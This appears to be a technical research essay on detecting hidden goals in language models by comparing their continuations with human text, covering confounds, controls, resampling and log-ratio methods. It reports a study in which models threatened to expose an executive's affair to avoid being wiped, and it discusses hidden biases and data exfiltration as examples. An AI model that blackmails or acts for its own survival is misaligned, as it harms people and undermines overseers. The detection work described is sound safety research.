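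Some tests allow for harmless differences. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), which describes a newer test for model substitution, Gao and colleagues also considered a version that accepts either 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic as genuine. A tester looking for goals can similarly decide in advance how small a gap would be unimportant, and report a confidence interval for each gap as well as a p-value. In the example with 400 reviews, a measured gap of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.34, so the model might add anywhere from one sales pitch every sixteen reviews to one every three.

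A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large, because the test may have had too few pairs to detect it. To show that a gap is negligible, the tester needs an equivalence test, which requires the whole confidence interval (usually a 90% one) to lie within limits chosen in advance. If the true gap is zero, the tester needs about 1,700 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction.

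*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses equivalence tests to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. It also compares two samples from the same unmodified model to confirm that the method finds no difference when there is none. porby's tester could run the same check by replacing the recorded continuation with a second generated one. If significant gaps appeared more often than the chosen false alarm rate, something would be wrong with the scoring or the statistics.

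Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model's variability and not from the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Each quality needs its own rule because an overall score can hide changes. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them clearly had.

The size of a shift in standard deviations is also a poor measure of the harm it could do. Suppose one in 10,000 scripts written by people deletes a security log without permission, and the model does this twice as often. The shift is 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 235,000 pairs. But if the model writes 100 million scripts a year, it will delete 10,000 more logs than people would have. A bias of 0.2 standard deviations towards exclamation marks would be far easier to detect but would do almost no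 harm.

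## Ruling out causes other than a goal

A gap can be statistically significant and large enough to matter without being due to a goal. Every language model gets some probabilities wrong, and those errors shift the average of almost any reward. The usual causes of such a gap are the sampling settings, errors that build up as the model continues its own output, differences in length, and habits of style. Each tends to push a given score in a particular direction, so the sign of a gap helps identify its cause.

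### Sampling settings

Most software that runs language models has a temperature setting. At temperature τ, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. In the kettle example, a temperature of 0.8 raises the probability of "boil" from 0.60 to 0.66 and lowers that of "sing" from 0.05 to 0.03.

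Even a slightly lower temperature can hide a goal. In the earlier reviews, people urge a purchase at 10% of the ten places, and the biased model does so at 12%. If each place is a single choice between urging and not urging, lowering the temperature to 0.9 reduces the biased model's rate to 9.9%, almost the same as people's. At 0.8 the rate falls to 7.7%, so the model seems to discourage purchases. An accurate model at 0.8 would urge a purchase at only 6.0% of places, which gives a gap of −0.40 per review, twice the size of the gap the goal produces at a temperature of 1.

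Truncation is cruder than a low temperature because it removes the less probable tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. In the kettle example, setting p to 0.9 keeps "boil" and "whistle" but removes "sing". Both truncation and a low temperature therefore tend to produce negative gaps for rare events, such as leaked passwords, and positive gaps for common ones.

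Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation, as porby's pseudocode does, keeps the sampling settings from causing gaps between the continuations and real text. Some software truncates by default, so the tester should check. People use other settings because they improve the text, but whatever makes the text need improving also causes gaps.

### Errors that build up

When a model continues its own output, a small mistake puts it in a slightly unfamiliar context, which makes another mistake more likely. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby imagines a model's output drifting from "a vaguely professional Q&A service to obsessive stalker". A tester could easily take that drift for a goal, because the text becomes steadily more insistent.

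Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this drift by comparing two averages. One is the model's log loss on human continuations. The other is the model's entropy, which is the same quantity calculated on continuations that the model wrote itself:

loss = average of −ln p(y | x) over recorded continuations

entropy = average of −ln p(ŷ | x) over generated continuations.

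For an accurate model, loss and entropy are equal. Loss minus entropy is the reward gap for the reward R = ln p(y | x), which measures how predictable the model finds a text. porby's most obvious candidate for a goal is making later text easier to predict, and a model with that goal should have a positive gap. The study therefore in effect reports a reward gap for that goal.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 short stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. For each text, the model received 128 tokens of the human version, plus the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and generated up to 1,024 tokens.

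The gap was negative. As the text went on, the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own text kept rising. The suspected goal would instead have made their writing more predictable as it got longer.

Increasing model size helped very little with prose. Among the newer families, the error in entropy scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. At those rates, cutting the error tenfold would take a model about 50 million times as large for prose, but only about 700 times for code. In the older families, larger models were no better on prose. The newest of these models came out in 2024, so the figures for current ones may differ.

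In a simple explanation from Cao and colleagues, a model sometimes produces a token it saw only once in training, and this derails everything that follows. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 per token, about 2% of continuations have derailed after 200 tokens and about 10% after 1,000. More training data makes unfamiliar tokens rarer, but only slowly, because language has many rare words. In their simplified model, the chance of derailing is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data and α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. They measured α as 1.5 for the code and about 1.1 for the stories. A thousand times as much data would therefore cut the chance tenfold for code but only halve it for stories.

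As errors accumulate, a model's text can become incoherent. One sample drifted from soft drinks to a maple syrup recipe to Nashville, and another broke down into fragments of web code. Such text rarely reaches a chess win or a completed sale, so accumulated errors usually produce a negative gap for outcomes that require coherent writing. They produce a positive gap for rules that nonsense can trigger, such as one that flags unusual commands in a script.

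The negative gap doesn't completely clear these models of wanting predictable text, since a weak preference for predictability could be hidden by stronger drift in the other direction. To separate the two, a tester could examine single choices in human text, before any of the model's own errors have entered the context. For each likely next token v, the tester has the model write several continuations and estimates h(v), the entropy of what would follow. They then adjust the model's probabilities,

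p_γ(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(−γ h(v)),

and find the γ that predicts the human authors' choices best. A negative γ would mean that the model had been giving too much probability to tokens that lead to predictable text.

This borrows from a procedure that Cao and colleagues designed to correct a model's entropy without raising its loss. They call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every token in the vocabulary at every step. A tester, though, would need estimates only for a few likely tokens at selected positions.

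Such a correction would not by itself be evidence of a goal. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), an earlier study of rising entropy, shows that a suitable tilt can calibrate a model to a score while improving its predictions, if the score's variance is bounded. This result holds whatever caused the model's original error.

Sampling settings can also create the gap that a preference for predictability would produce. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, entropy fell and log loss rose. The two were equal at some temperature, and below it the models' text was too predictable. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions had a similar effect, and the largest fine-tuned models had too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception, though the researchers suspect that their software split its text into tokens incorrectly. A positive gap in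 a fine-tuned assistant is therefore weak evidence of a preference for predictability.

### Length

When a test lets both continuations run to their natural end, a difference in length can cause a gap. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* compared persuasive messages by people and by language models, and the models' messages averaged 237 words while people's averaged 200. If people urge the reader to act once per message on average, a model that does so at the same rate per word will average 1.19 times per message. The extra length alone produces this gap of 0.19, which is almost as large as the 0.20 from the biased reviewer.

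Dividing by the number of words corrects for length in simple counts but not in every score. The share of different words in a text falls as the text gets longer, because common words repeat. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) left this measure out of a comparison of student and machine writing for that reason. It is safer to score the same number of tokens from each continuation and report the result next to the one for complete texts. The complete texts are still needed because a model with the goal of prolonging a conversation would do so partly by writing more.

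### Style

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) used almost the same design as porby's test, but to study grammar and rhetoric rather than goals. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they gave language models 500 words of a human text and asked for the next 500. They then counted 66 features of the continuations, such as verb forms and kinds of clause, and compared the counts with those for human writing.

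Fine-tuned models used present participial clauses ("Smiling, she closed the door") two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "improvement") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. A classifier that had to identify the source of a text, either a person or one of six models, was right 66% of the time. Guessing would be right 14% of the time if the seven sources were equally common.

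A model's overuse of participial clauses is very unlikely to reflect a goal. Yet these grammatical differences are far larger than the 20% excess of sales talk in the earlier example, and they can affect rewards that seem unrelated to grammar. Reinhart and colleagues found that the models favoured a dense, academic style even when the prompt was fiction or a television script. A judge that associates this style with expertise would rate the model's medical advice as more authoritative than a doctor's, which gives a positive gap for authority and probably a negative one for warmth or informality.

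Comparing base models with fine-tuned ones helps trace the cause of a gap. The journal version of *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports that differences from human writing were larger for fine-tuned models than for base models and persisted as models grew. So if a gap appears only after fine-tuning, along with a general shift in style, that shift is a plausible explanation. But fine-tuning could also have introduced a goal, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

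A tester also needs to know how much human writing varies from one passage to the next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares a model's continuation with the human one, then divides the average difference by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive passages of human text. On this scale, a model's style counts as unusual only if it differs from the human continuation by more than consecutive human passages normally differ from each other. The same baseline is useful for porby's rewards if the tester allows for scores that change systematically through a text. For example, reviewers may urge a purchase more often towards the end of a review.

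### Changing what the words achieve

Removing these causes one at a time never eliminates every possible error. A more informative test changes the situation so that an error and a goal would have different effects.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

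Their main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse goes where it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. Suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides opposite to its choice, and lets the mouse learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left, while one with a habit of choosing right will keep choosing right.

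A further change is to give the mouse the same amount of cheese wherever it ends up. It should then stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it had cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Applying this to a language model takes care because the people whose writing it predicts also have goals. When a kettle sells out, a salesman stops recommending it, and an accurate model of the salesman does the same. The tester therefore has to measure changes in the reward gap rather than changes in the text. The tester also has to find real texts that already describe the new situation, or pay people to write them, because editing the prefix of an existing letter would leave a continuation written for the old situation.

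A tester can distinguish a goal from a habit of wording by using texts where the same words would no longer serve the goal. Suppose a model urges purchases too often in product reviews. The tester could try reviews of discontinued products, which nobody can buy. If the model has a goal of increasing sales, it should now urge purchases no more often than human reviewers do. If it just overuses sales phrases, it should still use too many.

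The size of the gap can mislead, however, because human reviewers also urge fewer purchases when the product is unavailable. Suppose their rate falls from 10% of places to 2%. If the model's habit multiplies the odds of a sales phrase by the same factor as before, the model's rate will be 2.4%, and the gap will shrink from 0.20 per review to 0.04. A tester could mistake this smaller gap for the disappearance of a goal. Comparing odds avoids the mistake, but detecting such a small gap takes about 1,700 pairs.

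Texts in which people still use the words often make a better test. For example, novels sometimes contain salesmen who promote imaginary products, which no reader can buy. If a model's excess of sales talk is just as large in these scenes, the model probably has a habit of using sales phrases rather than a goal of selling products.

Situations that reverse the effect of an action provide an even better test. Suppose a model gives White too many captures in chess, and White also wins too often. In antichess, where players try to lose their pieces, a model that favours White winning should help White lose its pieces. A model that only expects White to win material would still give White too many captures, so White would lose too often.

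A tester can block one route to a suspected goal and check whether the model takes another. Suppose a model's scripts send data to an outside server more often than human programmers' scripts do. The tester then uses prefixes from scripts for machines with no network connection. If the model now copies data to removable drives more than people do in such scripts, but did not when a network was available, its errors are tied to getting data off the machine rather than to a particular command. A learned overuse of an upload command would not explain this change.

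Kenton and colleagues require that an agent's decision stop responding to an outcome once the decision can no longer affect it. A model biased towards White winning should therefore have its largest gap in games that either side could win, where the outcome is easier to influence. For a small tilt β, the gap is roughly β times the variance of the outcome. If β is 0.1, White wins about 2.5 percentage points too often from positions where the true chance is 50%, but only about 0.5 points too often where it is 95%.

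Ordinary errors may also have larger effects in open positions, so a rising gap is not enough to show a goal. The tester should check whether the gap keeps the same sign and rises in proportion to the variance across different openings and levels of skill. They can also examine White's moves in games that are already decided, where a goal of winning would have little effect but a habit would persist.

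The altered task must also be about as difficult as the original. In Arghal and colleagues' grid worlds, the model's behaviour was robust to changes that didn't make the task harder, but sensitive to changes in difficulty. An antichess test would therefore reveal little about a model that can barely follow the rules.

Even when tasks are equally difficult, a model that fails to adapt may still be harmful. Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally does not count as an agent under their definition after training ends, because it can no longer change when its actions start to have different effects. They would count the policy and the training process that produced it, taken together, as an agent. A language model can at least respond to changes described in its prefix, so these checks can detect some goals. But training could leave it with a fixed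 tendency to promote one brand of kettle, even in reviews of discontinued kettles. This tendency would look like a habit in every check, but it would still bias the model's predictions and be undesirable in a component for a corrigible system.

### Models with known answers

A tester can check whether the whole procedure works by running it on models already known to have or lack a goal. The positive control has a goal that the test should detect, and the negative control has no goal but makes errors of similar size.

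The simplest positive control needs no training. The tester generates continuations with the base model, keeps every one that earns a reward of 1, and keeps each one that earns 0 with probability exp(−β). The remaining texts follow the tilted distribution exactly. Suppose reviews that urge a purchase earn a reward of 1, and 40% of accurate reviews do so. With β = 0.2, the tester keeps 82% of the other reviews, and the share that urge a purchase rises to 44.9%. If the base model is otherwise accurate, the test needs about 1,600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this increase. A tester who can't detect this control shouldn't draw any conclusion from a zero gap in the original model.

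This control checks the scoring and the statistics, but it doesn't resemble a goal that a network learned. A copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning to increase sales would be a closer approximation. Predictors conditioned on a goal, which porby proposed as a source of training data for goal detectors, could provide more examples. A colleague should choose the goals, including some that aren't on the list of reward functions, and keep them secret. The results would then show how often the list detects a goal that its author didn't anticipate.

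For the intervention checks, the tester needs a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to use sales phrases slightly too often in every kind of text. In ordinary reviews, this copy's gap should match that of the copy trained to increase sales. If the two copies still look the same in scenes from novels and in reviews of discontinued products, the checks can't distinguish a habit from a goal, at least for these models.

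A negative control should have the same log loss as the suspect model. It can be made by adding small random changes to an accurate model's output probabilities until its loss is equally high. The control's gaps across 100 reward functions show what undirected errors of that size look like. If the suspect model's gaps fit the same pattern, there is little reason to think its errors serve an outcome.

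Random changes don't imitate real errors very well. They tend to flatten the probabilities, whereas real models also make systematic errors of grammar and fact. An earlier saved version of the same model has more realistic errors, but its loss is usually higher, and it may already have acquired the goal. Because these negative controls are imperfect, using several is better than using one. If a gap is much larger than in any of these controls, ordinary inaccuracy becomes a less convincing explanation.

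### When the model lacks the ability

A gap of zero can also have more than one cause. A small model could have a preference for White in chess but be unable to identify the moves that help White win. Its preference would then have no consistent effect on the results, and the test would not detect it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from goal-directedness in tasks where the prompt states the goal. They define goal-directedness as

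GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score with the model's abilities − random score).

A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure them any number of times with an inaccurate tool. The researchers first test the model on measuring alone and record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations that add such errors to the true heights and pick the two blocks that seem tallest. This gives the height of the tower the model would build if it measured as carefully as it can. If this height is 17 cm, a random choice of blocks gives 15 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

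Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, meaning that they did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement of blocks almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement and handle interruptions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained below what its abilities allowed.

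The method assumes that a model uses its abilities more fully on a small task than on a large one. If a model is careless with both, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Repetition can also be mistaken for persistence. When the researchers counted measurements as a separate sign of persistence, some weaker models got stuck repeating the same command, so the researchers reported medians instead of averages.

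Everitt and colleagues also note that they measured only goals stated in the prompt. A model that measured each block once might have been following a learned preference for short answers. Its low score would then result from a conflict between two goals, and a researcher could not identify the second from the score alone.

porby's tester is looking for goals that no prompt has stated, but can use the same separation. Before interpreting a gap of zero, they should find out how far the model can move the score when the context openly calls for it. In product reviews, they could add a note to the prefix saying that the author earns a commission on every sale. If this raises the average from 1.0 sentences urging a purchase to 3.0, the model clearly knows how to promote a product, and a zero gap without the note is some evidence that it isn't trying to. If the average rises only to 1.05, the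 model may be unable to write sales talk, or may not have understood the note.

For chess, the tester could change the players' names so that White is a world champion and Black is a beginner. If White then wins no more often in the model's continuations, a zero gap in ordinary games is almost no evidence about whether the model favours White. A larger model trained on the same data might have the same preference and enough skill to act on it, so the tester would have to repeat the comparison with that model.

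## Finding where in the text the bias arises

The reward gap is a difference between the scores of whole continuations, so it doesn't show which words produced it. A tester who finds a gap of 0.20 in product reviews can't tell whether the model urges purchases slightly too often throughout or far too often in the last sentence. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby outlines two finer tests. One samples many continuations from a single position in a text. The other compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of a reference.

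### Sampling many continuations from one position

porby calls the first test spot experimentation. The tester picks a position that seems risky or interesting and samples many continuations from there and from nearby positions. Each token then gets a score for how strongly the model's choices at that spot favour a goal. porby gives no formula for the score, but the idea is easy to put into practice.

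Suppose a kettle review contains the question "Would I buy it again?", and the next word will be "Yes" or "No". The tester has the model write 100 continuations after each word and scores every review from 0 to 1 for how strongly it urges the reader to buy a kettle. The average is 0.8 after "Yes". It is still 0.4 after "No", because unhappy reviewers often recommend a different kettle. If the model overestimates the probability of "Yes" by ten percentage points, the average score rises by 0.04. At a choice between "kettle" and "appliance", the two averages might be equal, and an error of the same size would not change the score.

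Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for every token of a model's answers. For each position in an answer by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, they listed up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations from each alternative and used a second model to extract the final answers. They then used a statistical model to look for positions where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

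At least one abrupt change occurred in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions, 7% of short stories and none of the answers about coin flips. In one answer about an actress, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, the continuations converged on the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In an arithmetic problem, the changes unexpectedly came at opening brackets.

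Analysing each answer took about a million tokens, or $2, so Bigelow and colleagues analysed only 30 examples per task. An estimate from 30 continuations is also rough. If half of them reach a given outcome, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and with 100 continuations it is still 5. The method is therefore best used on texts where the basic comparison has already found a bias.

Changes of this kind show where a small bias would have the most effect. But a model with no goal can have many of them, because a real reviewer's answer to "Would I buy it again?" also determines much of what follows.

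### When a bias has no single location

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applies resampling to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In one experiment, a model plays an assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some of its answers threaten to expose him. From each of four models, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

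Some of these sentences were statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". They had almost no influence on the outcome, since removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues say that this isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation, because a model's internal workings may not match what it writes. The result still suggests that a reward function for self-preservation should score what happens in a text rather than how often a character talks about survival.

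Two details of the method matter for porby's test. When a sentence is removed, the model often writes the same idea later, so the researchers resampled until the idea stayed out. They also found that sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts changed the outcome much less than alternatives the model had produced at that point. A tester should likewise choose among tokens that are probable in context rather than insert unlikely ones.

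Another of their experiments is closer to porby's problem because it involves a known bias that the text doesn't mention. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and sampled 100 answers, repeating this with one more sentence each time.

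The share of answers matching the missing hint usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The whole piece of reasoning leaned slightly towards B. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. If a goal in a model's parameters works in the same way, testing a single position could easily miss it. This is only an analogy, though, because the hint was in the prompt and not in the parameters.

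Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it requires. In a further experiment, on how a model assesses job applicants, they reduced this by resampling only once from each sentence. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a CV and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters. Averaging within each cluster gave precise estimates, even though the estimates for individual sentences were imprecise. A tester with thousands of reviews could do the same for sentences that offer a discount or mention a rival product.

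### Following the model's forecast through a real text

Resampling shows how much a choice affects the reward, but not whether the model makes that choice too often. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, the tester still needs to know how often real reviewers write "Yes". The tester can estimate this by averaging over many recorded reviews.

At any point in a recorded review, the average score of the model's continuations is a forecast of the final score. As the tester adds the real words one by one, an accurate model's forecast changes but does not rise or fall on average. The forecast of a model biased towards the reward starts too high and falls on average, because real authors choose words that lead to high scores less often than the model predicts.

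In the earlier example, a review has ten places where a sentence could urge a purchase. People urge one at 10% of these places, and the model does so at 12%. Before the first place, the model's forecast is therefore 1.2 such sentences per review. The real text at the first place adds 0.1 on average, and the model predicts 0.12 for each of the nine places left, so the average forecast falls to 1.18. It falls by another 0.02 at each later place and ends at 1.0. If the whole bias were in the last place, the average forecast would stay at 1.2 until then and drop by 0.2 there.

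Within each text, the falls add up to the model's average score from the prefix minus the recorded score. The average of this difference over all texts is the reward gap, so the method divides the gap among the positions in a text. It also partly avoids the problem of accumulated errors, because every forecast starts from words a person wrote, although the continuations can still drift.

A fall at one position in one review is weak evidence, since that author may have made an unusual choice. The tester has to average over many reviews, grouping comparable positions, such as all closing sentences. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a recorded continuation of ten sentences with 20 tokens each, sampling 100 continuations from the start of each sentence to the end of the text takes about 110,000 tokens, compared with 200 for one ordinary continuation.

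### Comparing the full distributions

Both methods above use only samples of the model's output. The second of porby's finer tests, which he calls direct distribution analysis, instead compares the model's probabilities for every token with accurate ones and checks whether the differences favour a reward.

This requires knowing how good each token is for the reward. Let h be the text so far, q the accurate probabilities (or those of some reference model) and p the tested model's. The value of a position, V(h), is the average reward if the reference writes everything from h onwards. The value of a token, Q(h, v), is the average reward if the next token is v and the reference writes the rest. The token's advantage is the difference:

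A(h, v) = Q(h, v) − V(h).

A positive advantage means the token leads to more reward than usual from that position. The advantages always average to zero when weighted by the reference's probabilities.

Now suppose the model has a goal in the form of a tilt, so that it weights whole continuations by exp(βR). Its probability for the token v is then the reference's probability, multiplied by the average weight of all continuations that begin with v and divided by the average weight of all continuations:

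p(v | h) = q(v | h) · E[exp(βR) | h, v] / E[exp(βR) | h].

For small β, the average of exp(βR) is approximately exp(β × the average of R). Taking logarithms gives

ln [p(v | h) / q(v | h)] ≈ β · [Q(h, v) − V(h)] = β · A(h, v).

The log ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about β times the token's advantage. A goal about the end of a text affects the probabilities of much earlier tokens, in proportion to how much they help achieve it.

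In the kettle review, suppose the reference gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each, and every continuation scores exactly 0.8 after "Yes" and 0.4 after "No". The value of the position is 0.6. A model with β = 1 has these probabilities:

| Next word | Reference | Score that follows | Advantage | Model | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.599 | +0.180 |
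| No | 0.50 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.401 | −0.220 |

The two log ratios differ by 0.4, and so do the two advantages, so the slope is 1, which equals β. The model's average score from this position is 0.64 instead of 0.60. Both log ratios are 0.02 lower than β times the advantage because the model's probabilities must add up to 1, so a regression should include a constant.

To estimate β for a real model, the tester collects log ratios and advantages for many tokens at many positions and fits a line through them. The slope of the line is the estimate, which would be about 0.2 for the model that urges a purchase at 12% of places.

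One run of each model gives the exact probabilities, whereas sampling tokens would take about 190 draws to distinguish a probability of 0.60 from 0.50 at the usual 80% power. When the tilt is strong, however, the slope is only approximate. For example, if 0.8 and 0.4 are the chances of a reward of 1 rather than fixed scores, then at β = 1 the log ratios differ by 0.34 instead of 0.4, and the slope is 0.85 instead of 1. At β = 0.1, the error is only about 1%.

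### Estimating the advantages

Estimating the advantages takes the most computation. The tester can do this by sampling continuations, but noise in the estimates makes the slope too small. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, about half of all continuations earn it, and the true advantages have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 30 continuations per token, the noise is larger than the advantages, and the slope is less than a quarter of β. With 1,000 continuations per token, it is about 91% of β.

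The tester can instead make two independent estimates of each advantage from separate continuations, which takes less compute. The tester then divides the covariance between the log ratios and the first estimate by the covariance between the two estimates. The noise in the two estimates is unrelated, so with enough tokens the result comes close to β even if each estimate is poor.

porby suggests training a network to predict the values, as is common in reinforcement learning. His version would learn from a policy already trained to maximise the reward, and the tester would check whether the model's errors lean the same way. For a weak tilt, values under the reference are more suitable, because the rest of the text will be close to what the reference would write. For example, a chess move that wins only if a perfect player follows it up has a high value for that player but a low one for a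 beginner. porby concedes that nobody could train a reliable network for every reward function.

The regression can also include the earlier check with discontinued products. The tester fits a separate constant for each token, so the slope depends only on how the model's use of the same token varies between contexts. If the model overuses "order" equally in reviews of available and discontinued kettles, the constant absorbs the excess and the slope is zero. The slope is positive if the excess appears only where the word can lead to a sale.

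### The base model as a reference

Recorded text has only one token at each position, so it provides no distribution to compare with the model's. If the author wrote "Yes", the accurate probability of "Yes" could have been 0.5 or 0.9. For a fine-tuned model, the base model (porby's approximate standard) can provide a distribution for the comparison.

This relies on the assumption that the base model has no goal of its own, because the comparison measures the effect of fine-tuning rather than the distance from accurate prediction. Suppose the base model has a tilt of 0.2 towards purchases. If fine-tuning leaves the tilt unchanged, the log ratios between the two models have no slope. If fine-tuning raises the tilt to 0.5, the slope is 0.3. If fine-tuning removes the tilt, the slope is −0.2, and the fine-tuned model seems to be biased against purchases even though it is the more accurate of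 the two.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that base models are neutral. It compares Google's Gemma models with Meta's Llama models on words related to agency (such as achievement and independence) and communion (such as warmth and cooperation). The two families give these words different probabilities, both before and after fine-tuning. The same difference appears in reward models, which score text for reinforcement learning, built from these base models. Different training data could explain this without either model having a goal. But comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base model will not reveal a bias it inherited from that base model.

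*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* also treats the log ratio between two base models as a reward, to find the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. The raw log ratio works badly because many tokens have very low probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in 100 million, the log ratio is 4.6, far larger than anything in the kettle example, although neither model is likely to write the token. The study corrects for this by changing how it weights the probabilities. In the regression, weighting each token by its reference probability has a similar effect.

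A customer service model should be more polite than its base model, so a positive slope for politeness is not concerning. However, a positive slope for purchases would be concerning unless the developers had trained the model to sell.

Even pure imitation produces log ratios that look like a reward. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers with the usual log loss, is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. They also prove that the resulting model contains an implicit reward for every token, measured relative to a baseline. Training with this reward improved their models further. Finding that a fine-tuned model's log ratios fit some reward therefore doesn't show that the model learned to pursue anything beyond the next token.

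### When the relation is exact

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the link between log ratios and advantages is exact, however strong the tilt, if reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model reaches its ideal result. Their equation, with κ for the strength of the penalty, is

κ · ln [p(v | h) / q(v | h)] = r(h, v) + V\*(h, v) − V\*(h).

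Here r(h, v) is any reward for the token itself, and V\*(h, v) is the value of the position after adding v. The tilt strength β is 1/κ, so a weaker penalty means a stronger tilt.

The equation is exact because V\* is κ times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/κ), where R is the total reward still to come. This gives extra weight to the best continuations, unlike an ordinary average. In the kettle example with κ = 1, V\* is 0.62, while the ordinary average is 0.60. Subtracting 0.62 from 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.18 and −0.22, the log ratios in the table.

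Rafailov and colleagues tried this on a model that summarises Reddit posts. They had trained it on pairs of summaries, one preferred to the other, with no information about which words made the difference. In one post, the writer had been offered an entry-level job at $38,000. The researchers changed the summary to say it was a management job at $250,000. The log ratios between the trained model and the original model changed mainly at these two false details.

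This is encouraging for a tester who wants to find individual words, but Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and say it needs larger studies. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns of a problem with similar methods that are trained only on whether a whole answer is correct. Such training constrains only the sum of the log ratios over the complete answer, but scoring an unfinished answer relies on the sum up to that point.

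### Recovering the reward used in training

If log ratios reflect the reward used in fine-tuning, it should be possible to infer that reward from the fine-tuned model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IR³*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, then tried to recover each one from text alone, without access to the reward model or the training records.

For each prompt, they took one response from the fine-tuned model and several from the original, four by default. They then trained a network to score the fine-tuned model's response highest. With enough data, a response's score approaches the log ratio of its probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original, plus a constant for each prompt, so it estimates the reward up to scale.

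The recovered scores ranked responses in much the same order as the real rewards. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's abstract gives only the highest of these figures. The recovered scores and real rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time.

Beigi and colleagues also used each recovered reward to train a new copy of the original model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new copy's answers to the first fine-tuned model's in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This check is useful because a reward can correlate highly with the real one and still produce different behaviour when used for training. The check doesn't show that the two rewards are the same, since different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

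Researchers split a recovered reward into interpretable components to find out what it favoured. For a model that had learned to write long answers, 22 components stood out, including ones for wordy explanations, repetition and unnecessary caveats. But identifying these components required roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone had to know what that behaviour looked like first.

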